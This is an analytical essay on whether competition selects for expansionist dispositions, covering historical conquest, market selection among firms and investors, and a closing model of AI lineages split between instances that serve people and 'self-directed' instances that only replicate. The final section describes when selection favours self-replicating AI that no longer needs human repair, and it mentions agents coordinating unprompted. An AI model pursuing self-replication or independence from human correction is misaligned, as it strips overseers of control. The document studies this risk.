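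The Incas are the most awkward exception, since they built an enormous empire without iron or horses. Turchin and colleagues suggest that llamas helped by carrying supplies. In *Toward a New Universal History?* (2026), the historian Walter Scheidel says that llamas do little to explain such a large and diverse empire. Scheidel is broadly sympathetic to the research and regrets that historians ignore it. Among the 20 most recent works citing the 2013 simulation, he found one archaeology paper and one dissertation on historical writing. The data has therefore had little scrutiny from historians, who are best placed to find mistakes in it.

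In *Historians respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, a response to an earlier Seshat paper about gods and social complexity, Slingerland and colleagues (2020) raised serious concerns about how the project turned history into codes. They complained, for example, that a code for religion in Shang China followed a minority opinion among specialists. Turchin replied in *They call it coding errors* that the critics counted every difference between Seshat and their own database as a Seshat error. Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues (2020) defended the project at greater length in *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born*. The team nevertheless retracted the paper on gods in 2021 because of how it had treated missing data. The 2022 study of war instead filled each gap many times with plausible values and checked how much the results varied.

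Independent checks remain scarce. A 2026 review, *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, found eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which used Seshat. *Cliodynamics and State Origins Theory* compares Turchin's conclusions with a separate collection of chiefdom data at the University of Pittsburgh, and favours several routes to statehood over a single main cause. Archaeologists writing for ProSocial World (2026) also describe diverse pathways, involving cooperation as well as coercion. This conflicts with Turchin's theory less than it may seem to, because he argues that war favours societies whose members cooperate on a large scale. The role of cooperation does count against a simpler account in which the most predatory rulers won.

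### The Nuer and the Dinka

Ethnography is more useful than a databank for studying differences in the disposition itself. The most famous case is that of the Nuer and the Dinka, two closely related cattle-herding peoples who lived side by side in what is now South Sudan and had similar technology. During the nineteenth century the Nuer roughly quadrupled their territory, mostly at the expense of the Dinka.

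In *The Segmentary Lineage* (1961), the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins explained Nuer expansion by the structure of Nuer society, in which family lines were nested inside larger ones. Two brothers might quarrel, but they would unite against a cousin, and all three would unite against a more distant relative. Very large numbers could unite against the Dinka, who were outsiders to every Nuer line. Sahlins called this an organisation for predatory expansion. He thought it developed among people pushing into land that others already occupied, whereas the Dinka had spread into emptier country and had less need of it.

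Raymond Kelly argued in *The Nuer Conquest* (1985) that marriage payments, rather than ordinary population pressure, drove the Nuer to expand. A Nuer groom's family had to give the bride's family a large number of cattle, more than the Dinka usually gave. Families therefore built up bigger herds, which needed more dry-season pasture.

If Kelly is right, the Nuer were disposed to expand because of customs that nobody adopted for the sake of conquest. Their wedding custom created a constant demand for cattle and land, and their system of alliances let them meet it by force. Both customs passed from parents to children and spread as the Nuer took over Dinka land. Selection could act on the difference between the two peoples because it was heritable, pasture was scarce, and nobody had the power to intervene. The case is about as close to a natural experiment on expansionist dispositions as the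 ethnographic record offers.

The Nuer expansion is also a single, disputed case. Peter Newcomer argued in 1972 that the Nuer were really Dinka whose way of life had changed, which would make the expansion as much a social change within one people as a conquest of one people by another. The historian Douglas Johnson traced the image of the fierce Nuer to hostile nineteenth-century sources and colonial officials, and gave more weight to floods, intermarriage and peaceful settlement. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who lived among the Nuer in the 1930s, thought that people of Dinka descent made up at least half of most Nuer tribes. Some were captives, but others had joined or married in. Nuer customs could therefore spread much faster than Nuer families did, and some of that spread may have come from people choosing to join, much as Ely's movers choose a neighbourhood, rather than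 from extermination.

The Anglo-Egyptian government that ruled Sudan in the early twentieth century curbed the expansion by using force to pacify the Nuer and drawing boundaries between them and the Dinka. Bridewealth and the lineages survived, and the Nuer still wanted cattle, but they had less opportunity to take land.

### Group replacement in New Guinea

Even where war destroys groups, selection among them may be slow. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson estimated its speed by using ethnographies of New Guinea to work out how many groups disappeared. Small communities there had fought one another with no state to stop them, and between about 2% and 31% of groups disappeared per 25-year generation, depending on the area.

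Most of the people in these groups survived. A typical community weakened over years of fighting, suffered a bad defeat, and broke up when its members went to live with relatives elsewhere. The group's customs disappeared with it, and its members often adopted those of their hosts.

Soltis and colleagues concluded that a custom which helped groups survive would take 500 to 1,000 years to become common in this way. To see roughly why, suppose groups with the custom have a 5% chance of vanishing in each generation, groups without it have a 15% chance, and all surviving groups are equally likely to split and fill the gaps. The odds that a group has the custom then rise by about 12% a generation. At that rate, the custom takes 41 generations, or just over a thousand years, to spread from 1% of groups to half.

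The estimated rate is fast enough to matter over the whole of history but too slow to explain most changes within a few centuries. The estimate also concerns customs that help a group survive in general, rather than expansion in particular. The ethnographies show how many groups disappeared, but they don't establish that the survivors were keener to take land. A group with reliable allies or a well-defended ridge might have lasted just as long.

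### Small states that survived

European history at first seems to show that expansion won. The sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. He explained the decline by arguing that "war made the state, and the state made war". Rulers needed money for armies, so they built systems to tax and borrow. Those systems let them fight larger wars, and rulers who could not keep up lost their territory.

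Hendrik Spruyt, in *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994), points out that kingdoms had rivals that were organised differently. The Hanseatic League, an association of trading towns around the Baltic and North Seas, was strong enough to defeat Denmark in 1370. Italian city-states such as Venice were rich and powerful. Spruyt argues that territorial states eventually outcompeted the League because they were better organised internally. A king could standardise coins and weights, limit free riding, and make treaties that bound his subjects. The League couldn't force its towns to honour its agreements, and other governments preferred partners with clear borders and a clear central authority. In this account, much of the selection happened through trade and diplomacy, and it favoured the ability to make credible promises. City-states had that ability too, and Venice remained independent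 until 1797.

Scott Abramson's *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2017) challenges Tilly more directly. Abramson assembled data on all European states between 1100 and 1790 and found that small ones kept thriving while warfare was supposed to be eliminating them. They were concentrated where towns had grown. To test whether towns were the cause, Abramson used changes in climate that made some places better able to feed large populations, and concluded that the growth of towns did lead to small independent states. Wealth from trade could buy walls, soldiers and allies, which could make a small state too expensive to conquer.

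Tilly's count and Abramson's data differ partly because Abramson's data end in 1790, and much of the consolidation happened soon afterwards. In Germany, some 300 territories had survived centuries of warfare inside the Holy Roman Empire, a loose federation whose courts and customs gave weak members some protection from strong ones. After Napoleon's armies broke up the empire, larger German states absorbed most of the smaller ones within about twenty years, and the German Confederation of 1815 had only 39 members.

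Geography also protected some states. *Spread of the cycles* attributes China's early and lasting unification to a single core of very productive farmland in the north, whereas mountains and other barriers divide Europe's best land. Levine and Modica's competing explanation is that Europe had stronger outsiders. Under either explanation, the same willingness to conquer gained a state much more in China than in Europe.

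### The costs of holding too much

Conquest can leave a state weaker. The historian Paul Kennedy called this "imperial overstretch" in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). A state's commitments grow until its economy can no longer support their defense. Spain under Philip II had silver from the Americas and the most feared army in Europe, but it defaulted on its debts four times.

Turchin's 2013 simulation includes a version of this, since a society's yearly chance of collapse rises with its size and falls with its number of ultrasocial traits. Suppose the base chance is 2%, each square adds 0.1 percentage points, and each trait subtracts 3 points. A society of 100 squares with three traits then has a 3% chance of collapse each year and an even chance of lasting about 23 years. If it doubles in size without gaining any traits, the yearly risk rises to 13%, and it has an even chance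 of lasting only about five years. A society therefore benefits from expansion only when its institutions keep up. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* notes that many historical societies shrank because they never developed the institutions to control larger areas, although increases in complexity were more common than decreases.

Overextension need not remove expansionists from the population, because rulers sometimes recognise the problem in time. In 117 CE the Roman emperor Hadrian gave up the lands in Mesopotamia that Trajan had just conquered, so Rome stopped expanding there without being replaced by another power. Other states keep overexpanding. Jack Snyder argued in *Myths of Empire* (1991) that great powers do this because the groups that profit from expansion, such as colonial traders and navies, are small and well organised, while the burden falls on everybody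 else. A policy that harms the state can then persist for decades, because selection inside the state favours the people who promote it.

### Conquest after 1945

Since the Second World War, governments have rarely conquered whole countries. Most of the world also agreed to rules against conquest, so the period is useful evidence on whether rules can stop selection for expansion.

The political scientist Mark Zacher examined territorial wars from 1648 to 2000 in *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001). About 80% of them ended with some territory changing hands before 1945, compared with about 30% afterwards. Even if every transfer had gone to the attacker, an attacker before 1945 would have had about an 80% chance of gaining land, so a war would have been worthwhile only if the land was worth more than 1.25 times the expected losses from fighting. After 1945, with about a 30% chance, the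 land would have had to be worth more than 3.3 times those losses.

Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that about half the states on a map of 1816 no longer exist, but that violent deaths of states became very rare after 1945. Before then, states caught between two rivals were especially likely to die, because each rival feared that the other would take them first. The Kingdom of Sardinia, which survived between France and Austria, therefore looks more like an exception than the rule. Today many states survive that could not defend themselves against their neighbours. The United Nations had 51 members when it began and now has 193, largely because of decolonisation.

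The Allies defeated and occupied Germany and Japan, two of the most expansionist powers of the 1930s, and oversaw new constitutions in both countries, including one in Japan that renounces war. In terms of the Price equation, this was a change in transmission, because both states continued but their later governments didn't inherit the policy of conquest.

It is harder to say how much of the decline the rules themselves caused, because other changes came at roughly the same time. Nuclear weapons made war between great powers far more dangerous. The United States was strong enough to protect many smaller countries and usually wanted their borders left alone. Land also matters less to a modern economy than trade and skills do. Comparing the years before and after 1945 can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the rules.

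Dan Altman's research suggests that the rules restrain aggression likely to cause a war, rather than all conquest. His paper *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) used more complete data and found that attempts to take part of a country remained much more common than earlier researchers had thought. Governments used to start a war and then occupy large territories. Now they more often seize a small area, preferably one with few inhabitants and no garrison, and hope the other side won't go to war over it. Seizures of this kind have not declined. Altman concludes that conquest declined because wars became less common.

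This is roughly what one would expect from rational governments when only actions above some threshold provoke a response. They can remain just as expansionist while aiming for gains just below it. Counting only large conquests would therefore exaggerate how far the expansionist disposition had faded.

Enforcement has varied with the power of the state that broke the rule. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council authorised force, and an American-led coalition drove Iraq out within seven months. Russia took Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 quickly, with very little fighting, and faced modest sanctions. In 2022 it returned to the older method and invaded the rest of the country. It declared four more regions to be Russian that September, and at the end of 2025 it held about a fifth of Ukraine. Russia has suffered very heavy losses in the war, so the invasion is poor evidence that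 conquest has become profitable again, but the rules did not prevent or reverse it. In the General Assembly, 143 countries condemned the annexations. The Security Council could have made a binding decision, but Russia used its veto as a permanent member to block the resolution.

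## What economics finds about selection among firms

Companies compete by winning customers, workers and capital that might have gone to a rival. They rarely take a rival's territory by force, and courts protect what the rival keeps. Economists have argued since 1950 about which firms survive this competition. Most wanted to know whether the survivors maximise profit, but their models and data also help show whether the survivors are the firms that accumulate the most.

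### Profit without intent

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that a market can fill up with profitable firms even if none of them aims at profit. Suppose thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict that only the travellers on it will keep going. Similarly, firms stay open only if they cover their costs, whatever their owners intended.

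To survive, a firm needs some profit, not the most it could possibly make, and it only has to do better than its actual competitors. Luck matters too. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are level again. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand years if their heirs took over. A company that has lasted a century may likewise have been lucky, or it may have had an excellent policy.

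In 1953 Milton Friedman went further and argued that natural selection justifies assuming that firms maximise profit. He wrote that a business that happens to act like a profit-maximiser will "prosper and acquire resources with which to expand". In this argument, firms expand because they make money, whether or not their owners wanted to expand.

The HET Website's *The Maximization Debates* describes an early objection from the economist Edith Penrose, who asked what creates competition if not people seeking profit. Alchian answered that selection acts on the profits firms actually make, whether or not they sought them. His answer explains why loss-making firms close, but not why new firms keep entering the market to compete with the survivors.

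The more damaging objection concerned inheritance. Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, pointed out that a firm's success this year spreads its way of making decisions only if the firm keeps deciding that way as it grows. A firm that chose well by accident may choose badly next year with twice the capital. Selection also requires the firm to use its profits to expand, which its owners may not want. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, was still working through the conditions under which markets could select profit-maximisers. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, acknowledge that they see no clear counterpart in markets to genetic transmission.

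Growth also changes prices, which affects which firms are profitable. In an influential model by Winter and Richard Nelson, prices are fixed and every firm can use the same technology, so the most profitable firms reinvest their earnings and take over. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, report that this process can fail when prices respond to growth. If the economy settles down, only profit-maximisers survive, but it may never settle, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones in the meantime.

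### Investors who save more

Selection for accumulation is clearest among investors. If two investors hold the same portfolio, their savings earn the same return, so the ratio of their wealth is multiplied each period by the ratio of their saving rates. Suppose one investor starts with 1% of all wealth and saves 98% of their wealth each period, while everyone else saves 95%. That investor will own half of all wealth after about 148 periods.

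The saver takes nothing from the others, who end up relatively poor because they spent more of their wealth earlier. If the saver never intends to use the money, saving might count as an expansionist disposition, though a very peaceful one.

Investors also differ in what they believe. Blume and Easley show that when investors can trade claims on every possible event (a "complete" market) and the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits, an investor's long-run fate depends on a survival index:

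survival index = ln β − Σ p ln(p/q)

Here β measures patience, and in the simplest version of the model it equals the investor's saving rate. The true probability of each event is p, the investor's estimate is q, and the sum measures how wrong those estimates are. Any investor whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses nearly everything.

Patience can therefore make up for mistakes. Suppose returns depend on tosses of a fair coin. The 95% savers know that it is fair, but the 98% saver thinks it lands heads 60% of the time. The mistaken saver still goes from 1% of the wealth to half, but takes about 430 periods on average instead of 148. The extra saving makes up for the error unless the saver's estimate is above about 62%. Prices in this model are wealth-weighted averages of investors' beliefs, so if a mistaken saver comes to hold most of the wealth, prices will reflect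 the error.

Aggressive bets work less well than high saving. An investor can have a high average gain and still become poorer over time, just as a lineage can shrink if it expands in good rounds but loses too much in bad ones. This is why Blume and Easley reject the argument that overconfident traders will survive because they have higher expected returns.

High saving can also fail to ensure an investor's survival. When investors cannot trade claims on every event, optimists may bid up an asset until saving is no longer worthwhile for better-informed investors, who sensibly spend more now. The optimists then end up with the wealth. Blume and Easley also describe an example by Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay in which the only assets are money and one risky investment, and a patient trader with correct beliefs does not survive. If the whole economy is growing or shrinking without limit,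 survival also depends on how readily investors give up consumption now for more later, so the survival index above is no longer enough to determine who survives.

Even when selection works, it can be "excessively slow", as Yan (2008) put it in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*. In the coin example, suppose an investor who thinks heads has a 55% chance competes with a rival who saves at the same rate and knows the coin is fair. The mistaken investor would take about 900 periods to fall from half of the wealth to 1%. If the mistaken investor saved 95.5% and the rival 95%, the mistaken investor would slowly win.

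*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) studies the same question for learning algorithms. It measures each algorithm's "regret", the amount by which its growth falls short of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. An algorithm survives only if its regret stays within a constant amount of every competitor's. If two algorithms start with equal wealth and the gap between their regrets grows as half the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, then after 10,000 rounds the one with more regret has 1% as much wealth as the other. Both have still learned well by the usual standards of computer science.

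Which algorithm wins depends on what its designers already know. A Bayesian learner, which updates the probabilities of a list of models, drives out more general methods if its list is finite and includes the true model. If the true model is missing, or if the learner makes small random errors when updating, a general method drives out the Bayesian. All these algorithms are designed to grow wealth as fast as possible, so the market selects among ways of learning rather than for a greater desire to accumulate.

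Other models also give reason to doubt that one type of trader always wins. LeBaron (2010) simulated a market in which wealth moved to the best forecasters if investors had one particular attitude to risk. With other attitudes, wealth could end up with investors whose forecasting methods were far from the best. In *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026), whether less rational traders persist depends on how they and more rational traders affect each other's returns, and on differences in the frictions the two groups face.

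### Firms that pay out too much

A firm must decide how much money to pay its owners and how much to keep. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) proved that a firm is certain to fail eventually if its manager's choices maximise the expected value of all payments to owners.

In their model, earnings vary randomly and a firm fails when its capital runs out. Extra capital protects it against a run of losses, but each additional dollar adds less protection. Beyond a certain level of capital, the owners would rather have the next dollar now, so the manager pays out everything above that level. Because the firm's capital is capped, a bad enough run of losses eventually makes it fail.

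Suppose a firm earns 10 a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20. If the interest rate is 5%, the manager does best for the owners by keeping up to about 84 in capital and paying out the rest. A firm that starts with that much capital lasts about 120 years on average. At an interest rate of 10%, the best limit is about 57, and a firm that starts with that much lasts only 28 years on average.

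A firm that pays its owners less can last much longer. If it pays them a fixed amount w each year, less than its average earnings m, then

probability of never failing = 1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / s)

where y is its starting capital and s is the variance of yearly earnings. With 84 to start and a payout of 5 a year, the firm in the example has about an 88% chance of never failing.

Dutta and Radner show that a firm can attract capital without paying investors as much as it could. If it is very productive, it can pay them the going rate while its manager keeps some of the surplus to build reserves. If new firms keep entering and some of them do this, the share of firms that maximise payouts shrinks towards zero.

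The exception is when anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. Investors would then fund only firms that maximised payouts. AI agents come closer to this than factories do, because an operator can start another copy in minutes. But an AI company also needs chips, staff and customers' trust, which are much harder to copy. In Dutta and Radner's model, even a short delay in copying allows some firms that pay out less to attract funding.

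The surviving firms in this model hold more capital out of caution rather than greed, although cash kept for bad years looks much like cash kept for buying rivals. The model also leaves out competition for customers. Dutta and Radner's preliminary work suggested that such competition guarantees neither the survival nor the failure of profit-maximisers.

### Gaining on rivals by hurting them

Saving is good for a firm whatever its rivals do. *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (Schaffer, 1989) describes a different case, in which a firm can improve its chances relative to its rivals through an action that lowers its own profit, as long as it lowers theirs more.

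Suppose two firms sell the same product. Each unit costs 10 to make, and the price is 100 minus the total number of units sold. If each firm maximises its own profit given the other's output, each makes 30 units.

| Firm A's output | Firm B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 |
| 45 | 30 | 25 | 675 | 450 |
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

When firm A raises its output to 45, it loses 225 in profit, but firm B loses 450. If only the more profitable firm survives, A survives. Once both firms produce 45, neither can become the more profitable one by cutting back, because the firm that cut back would earn 450, less than its rival. Economists have found that copying the most successful competitor leads to the same outcome, even with more than two firms.

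Here the firms lose but their customers gain, because the price falls from 40 to 10. Other contests have no such benefit. *The Evolutionary Logic of Feeling Small* (Alós-Ferrer and Ania, 2002) extends the argument to any contest with a similar structure, including lobbying. Suppose two firms want a licence worth 100, and each firm's chance of getting it equals its share of all lobbying. If they maximise their own expected gains, each spends 25 and expects a net gain of 25. If one firm spends 50 instead, its expected gain falls to about 17, but its rival's falls further, to about 8. Selection on relative success therefore leads both to spend 50, so together they spend as much as the licence is worth.

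The same happens when several users share a fishing ground or a pool of computing power. As long as using it brings in more than it costs, whoever uses the most gains the most, so selection pushes total use up until nobody gains anything. Of these economic models, this one comes closest to selecting for a tendency to take more than is useful, even to the taker.

The result depends on comparing each firm only with its direct rivals. A firm that floods its market earns 675, while firms in a market that no one has flooded earn 900 each. Investors who can choose among many markets will favor the ones that haven't been flooded. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, note that the standard equation for selection, which compares everyone with the whole population, rules out this kind of spite, and they propose a version based on local outcomes. A few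 large AI developers competing for the same customers are closer to the local case, although their investors can still move their money to other industries.

### How strongly real markets select

Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson tested what markets select for in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008). They used nearly 18,000 observations of American plants between 1977 and 1997, covering 11 products that vary little between makers, such as block ice and ready-mixed concrete. Their data included both prices and quantities, so they could tell apart plants that got more output from their inputs and plants that only charged more.

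About a fifth of the plants closed in each five-year period. Plants with demand one standard deviation above average were roughly five percentage points less likely to close, while plants one standard deviation more efficient than average were roughly one point less likely to close. Markets selected for profitability, and a plant with loyal customers nearby could be profitable without being especially efficient.

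Inefficient plants often survive. Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Some of that gap is probably measurement error, and some of the weaker plants are new and still learning. But the gap is still much larger than one would expect if competition quickly removed plants that fell behind.

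Selection could also work through growth, with better firms expanding faster. Alex Coad, in *Testing the Principle of "Growth of the Fitter"* (2007), found that French manufacturing firms with higher profits grew only slightly faster afterwards. Giovanni Dosi and colleagues compared manufacturing firms in the United States, Britain, France and Germany in *Productivity, Market Selection, and Corporate Growth* (2015). They found that productivity explained at most about a fifth of the differences in growth. Recent changes in a firm's productivity accounted for most of that, and its existing lead over competitors explained much less.

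A weak link between productivity and growth could still matter if its effect compounded for long enough. Suppose productivity explains 4% of the variation in firms' growth rates, and those rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A firm one standard deviation more productive than its rivals would then grow four percentage points faster. If its lead lasted, it would double in size relative to them in about 18 years.

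But leads don't usually last. In Foster and colleagues' data, an advantage in efficiency shrank by roughly a fifth each year, to about a third after five years. At that rate, the firm in the example stops gaining once it is only about 22% larger than it would have been without its lead. Winter's objection about inheritance therefore seems to fit real firms rather well. Advantages in demand lasted longer, with about 60% remaining after five years.

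*The Mortality of Companies* (Daepp et al., 2015) examined more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. Half of them disappeared within about ten years, mostly through mergers and acquisitions, and older companies were about as likely to disappear as younger ones. If markets had gradually selected companies with safer policies, as in Dutta and Radner's model, the risk of disappearing should have fallen with age. The comparison is imperfect because a company that another firm buys at a high price has not really failed.

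Selection may also have weakened. Ryan Decker and colleagues (2020), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, found that American businesses' hiring has become less responsive to differences in productivity since the 1980s. Productive firms still tend to expand and unproductive ones to shrink, but by less than before.

None of these studies measured whether firms were disposed to expand. They do show that the links Friedman described, from good decisions to profit and from profit to expansion, are both weak. A profitable firm may have no good way to grow, or its owners may prefer to withdraw the profit.

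### Managers who build empires

The people who run a company may want it to expand even when its owners don't, partly because larger companies pay their executives more. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier showed in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008) that among large American companies at any given time, executives' pay rises with roughly the cube root of company size. If the same relation holds for a company that doubles in size by buying others, its chief executive can expect about a quarter more pay, even if the shareholders gain nothing.

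Michael Jensen argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) that managers waste the most when a company has more cash than good projects. His main example was the oil industry, where companies kept spending heavily on exploration in the early 1980s despite poor returns.

Olivier Blanchard, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer found a cleaner test in *What Do Firms Do with Cash Windfalls?* (1994). They followed 11 companies that had received large sums from lawsuits without any improvement in their business prospects. The managers generally kept the money in the company and often spent it on unsuccessful acquisitions. Blanchard and his colleagues concluded that the managers were trying to keep their companies alive and independent, with themselves in charge. The sample is very small, but the managers' behaviour combines the caution in Dutta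 and Radner's model with a desire to expand.

Large acquisitions have sometimes lost the buyer's shareholders a lot of money. Sara Moeller, Frederik Schlingemann and René Stulz calculated in *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?* (2005) that shareholders of American acquirers lost $240 billion around deal announcements between 1998 and 2001, or 12 cents for every dollar spent on acquisitions. They lost $7 billion in the whole of the 1980s. A few very large deals caused most of the later losses, so the typical acquisition was not necessarily a disaster.

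Not all managers want an empire. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), studied the effects of American state laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Managers with more protection paid higher wages and closed fewer old plants, but they also opened fewer new ones. Productivity and profitability fell. Many of these managers seem to have used their greater freedom from owners to avoid trouble.

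Takeovers can punish managers who overexpand. In *Do Bad Bidders Become Good Targets?* (1990), Mark Mitchell and Kenneth Lehn found that companies whose acquisitions reduced their share price were more likely to become takeover targets themselves. A buyer could profit by replacing the managers and selling off what they had bought. Dutta and Radner add that takeovers are expensive, so the threat of one may limit a firm's accumulation without preventing it. A takeover also expands the buyer, whose own managers may be overexpanding.

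Antitrust law restricts some ways of expanding more than others. In the United States, a company may lawfully gain a monopoly by selling a better product, but regulators can sue to stop a merger that is likely to reduce competition substantially. Courts are also wary of punishing low prices. Since 1993 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs alleging predatory pricing to show that a rival sold below cost and could expect to recover its losses later. A predatory pricing claim against Firm A in the earlier example would fail, because the firm sells at 25 what it makes for 10.

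Firms also adapt to what regulators monitor. In December 2000 Congress raised the threshold above which most American mergers must be reported in advance, setting it at about $50 million from February 2001. Thomas Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) found that mergers between competitors then rose sharply among newly exempt deals. Altman found a similar pattern among governments, which kept seizing small areas after large conquests became rare.

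### Growth, thrift or efficiency

Market selection is fastest among new businesses, about half of which close within five years in the United States. It is much weaker among established firms. Few advantages last long enough to compound, and firms can copy a successful rival before it displaces them.

In the data, customer demand seems to help a firm most, and efficiency somewhat less. The case for thrift rests more on theory but is fairly good, because a firm with reserves can survive bad luck that would ruin a more efficient one. There is little evidence that markets favour expansion for its own sake. Expansionist managers often lose money for the company's owners, though they can carry on for years if the company is rich enough or too difficult to take over.

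The main reason for caution is that Schaffer's kind of competition selects for taking more when a few rivals share one market and only their relative success counts. Selection through losses also requires investors to eventually stop funding them. While investors are willing to fund AI companies' enormous spending, a company can expand well beyond what its customers pay for before the market tests whether the expansion was a good idea.

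## Mathematical models of AI populations

Since 2019, a few researchers have modelled AI developers and AI systems directly, instead of borrowing results about firms or societies. None of their models includes an expansionist disposition under that name. The closest they come is comparing AI systems that spend some of their resources on serving people with systems that spend everything on copying themselves. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, showed that natural selection can favour serving people even when it slows a system's growth in normal times, because it can work as insurance.

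### Serving people as insurance

The unit in this mathematical model is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard AI model. Instances that inherit the same policy form a lineage, such as one company's family of AI models. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year.

An aligned instance uses a fraction c of its resources to provide a service to people, such as public-health work, while a self-directed instance uses all of its resources to replicate. Alignment here refers only to behaviour, so an aligned instance needn't care about anyone. The inherited trait is f, the share of a lineage's instances that are aligned.

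In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves m successors and an aligned one leaves m(1 − c), so aligned instances multiply more slowly. But the instances of a lineage share weights, software and data centres, so a single failure can stop them all. Such a failure occurs in each generation with probability p. An instance then leaves h successors because the lineage can repair itself, plus H more if people restore it. People restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their help to aligned instances.

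The lineage's long-run growth rate per generation is

g(f) = p ln[h + H(1 − s + (2s − 1)f)] + (1 − p) ln[m(1 − cf)]

The first term covers shocks and the second covers normal generations, with logarithms because growth compounds.

Suppose each generation has a 2% chance of a shock, service takes 10% of an instance's resources, people restore only aligned instances, and AI systems can't repair themselves. A wholly self-directed lineage grows fastest until the first shock wipes it out, after 50 generations on average. A wholly aligned lineage survives every shock but leaves 10% fewer successors in every normal generation. A lineage that is 20% aligned does best. It leaves only 2% fewer successors in normal generations, and in the long run it outgrows the wholly aligned lineage by about 5% a generation.

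Under these ideal conditions, if the probability of a shock is below c, the share of its resources that the best lineage spends on people equals that probability, so people get little when shocks are rare.

People can also reward aligned instances in normal times. If the reward makes up for the resources an instance uses to serve people, selection favours complete alignment and no insurance is needed. If help is 95% accurate and service takes 10% of an instance's normal resources, a reward worth about 11% of those resources is enough. This seems more promising today, since customers pay AI companies every month but rarely have to rescue them.

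### When the insurance stops paying

Without such rewards, selection favours some alignment only if people direct their help accurately enough:

s > [(1 − p)c(1 + h/H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

For any given accuracy, it also requires that AI systems can't repair themselves too well:

h/H < (2s − 1)p / [(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

With a 2% chance of a shock and a 10% cost of service, alignment survives only if people direct their help with more than about 85.5% accuracy, even when AI systems can't repair themselves at all. If people direct their help perfectly, alignment disappears once the systems' own repair capacity reaches about 20% of what people provide.

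| Accuracy of human help | AI's own repair capacity, relative to human help | Aligned share that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 95% | 0% | 15% |
| 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 25% | 0% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |

The threshold for accuracy exists because aligned instances add less to a self-directed lineage's growth when people already restore much of the lineage by mistake. If 1% of the instances in a wholly self-directed lineage become aligned, the lineage loses about 0.10% of its growth in normal generations. With 95% accuracy, the share of the lineage that people restore after a shock rises from 5% to 5.9%. Because shocks happen 2% of the time, this adds about 0.33% to long-run growth, which is more than the loss. With 80% accuracy, the restored share rises only from 20% to 20.6%, which adds about 0.06% and doesn't make up for the loss.

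Self-repair has a similar effect. With perfectly directed help and a repair capacity of 10%, the same change adds about 0.19% to long-run growth, enough to outweigh its downside. At a capacity of 25%, it adds only about 0.08%, too little to do so.

These results assume that the instances in a lineage act independently, so that some can serve people while others replicate. If they all do the same thing in each generation, selection favours either complete alignment or none. In the example with perfectly directed help, this lowers the limit on self-repair from about 20% of human help to 0.6%. Copies of one model often behave alike, and they can coordinate without being told to, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The lower limit may therefore often be more realistic.

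### Shared benefits and growing numbers

Even if AI systems depend on a healthy, prosperous society, competition need not favour those that serve people. A lineage that improves public health also helps its competitors, which get the same healthy engineers and reliable power grid without contributing. Suppose one lineage devotes 10% of its resources to public health and its rival devotes nothing. Even if this doubles the growth of both, the ratio of the first lineage's size to the second's falls by 10% each generation, and after 20 generations it is 12% of its starting value. In the model, selection never favours alignment if people help aligned and self-directed instances equally.

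Human help can also be spread across too many AI instances to favour alignment. Suppose people can provide a fixed amount of help after each shock, and an instance's own repair capacity is at first 1% of the help people can give it. Once the AI population has grown about 20-fold, that ratio reaches 20%, and even perfectly directed help no longer favours any alignment, although neither people nor AI systems have become worse at repairs. If the AI population can keep growing without human help, alignment disappears for good. Otherwise, shocks keep cutting the population back, and alignment may return.

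How much this matters depends on the kind of help. Technicians can replace only a limited number of damaged chips in a week, but one software patch can repair a million copies. When Lo and Zhao study how the human and AI populations affect each other, they assume help like the patch, so the amount each AI system receives doesn't shrink as the number of systems grows.

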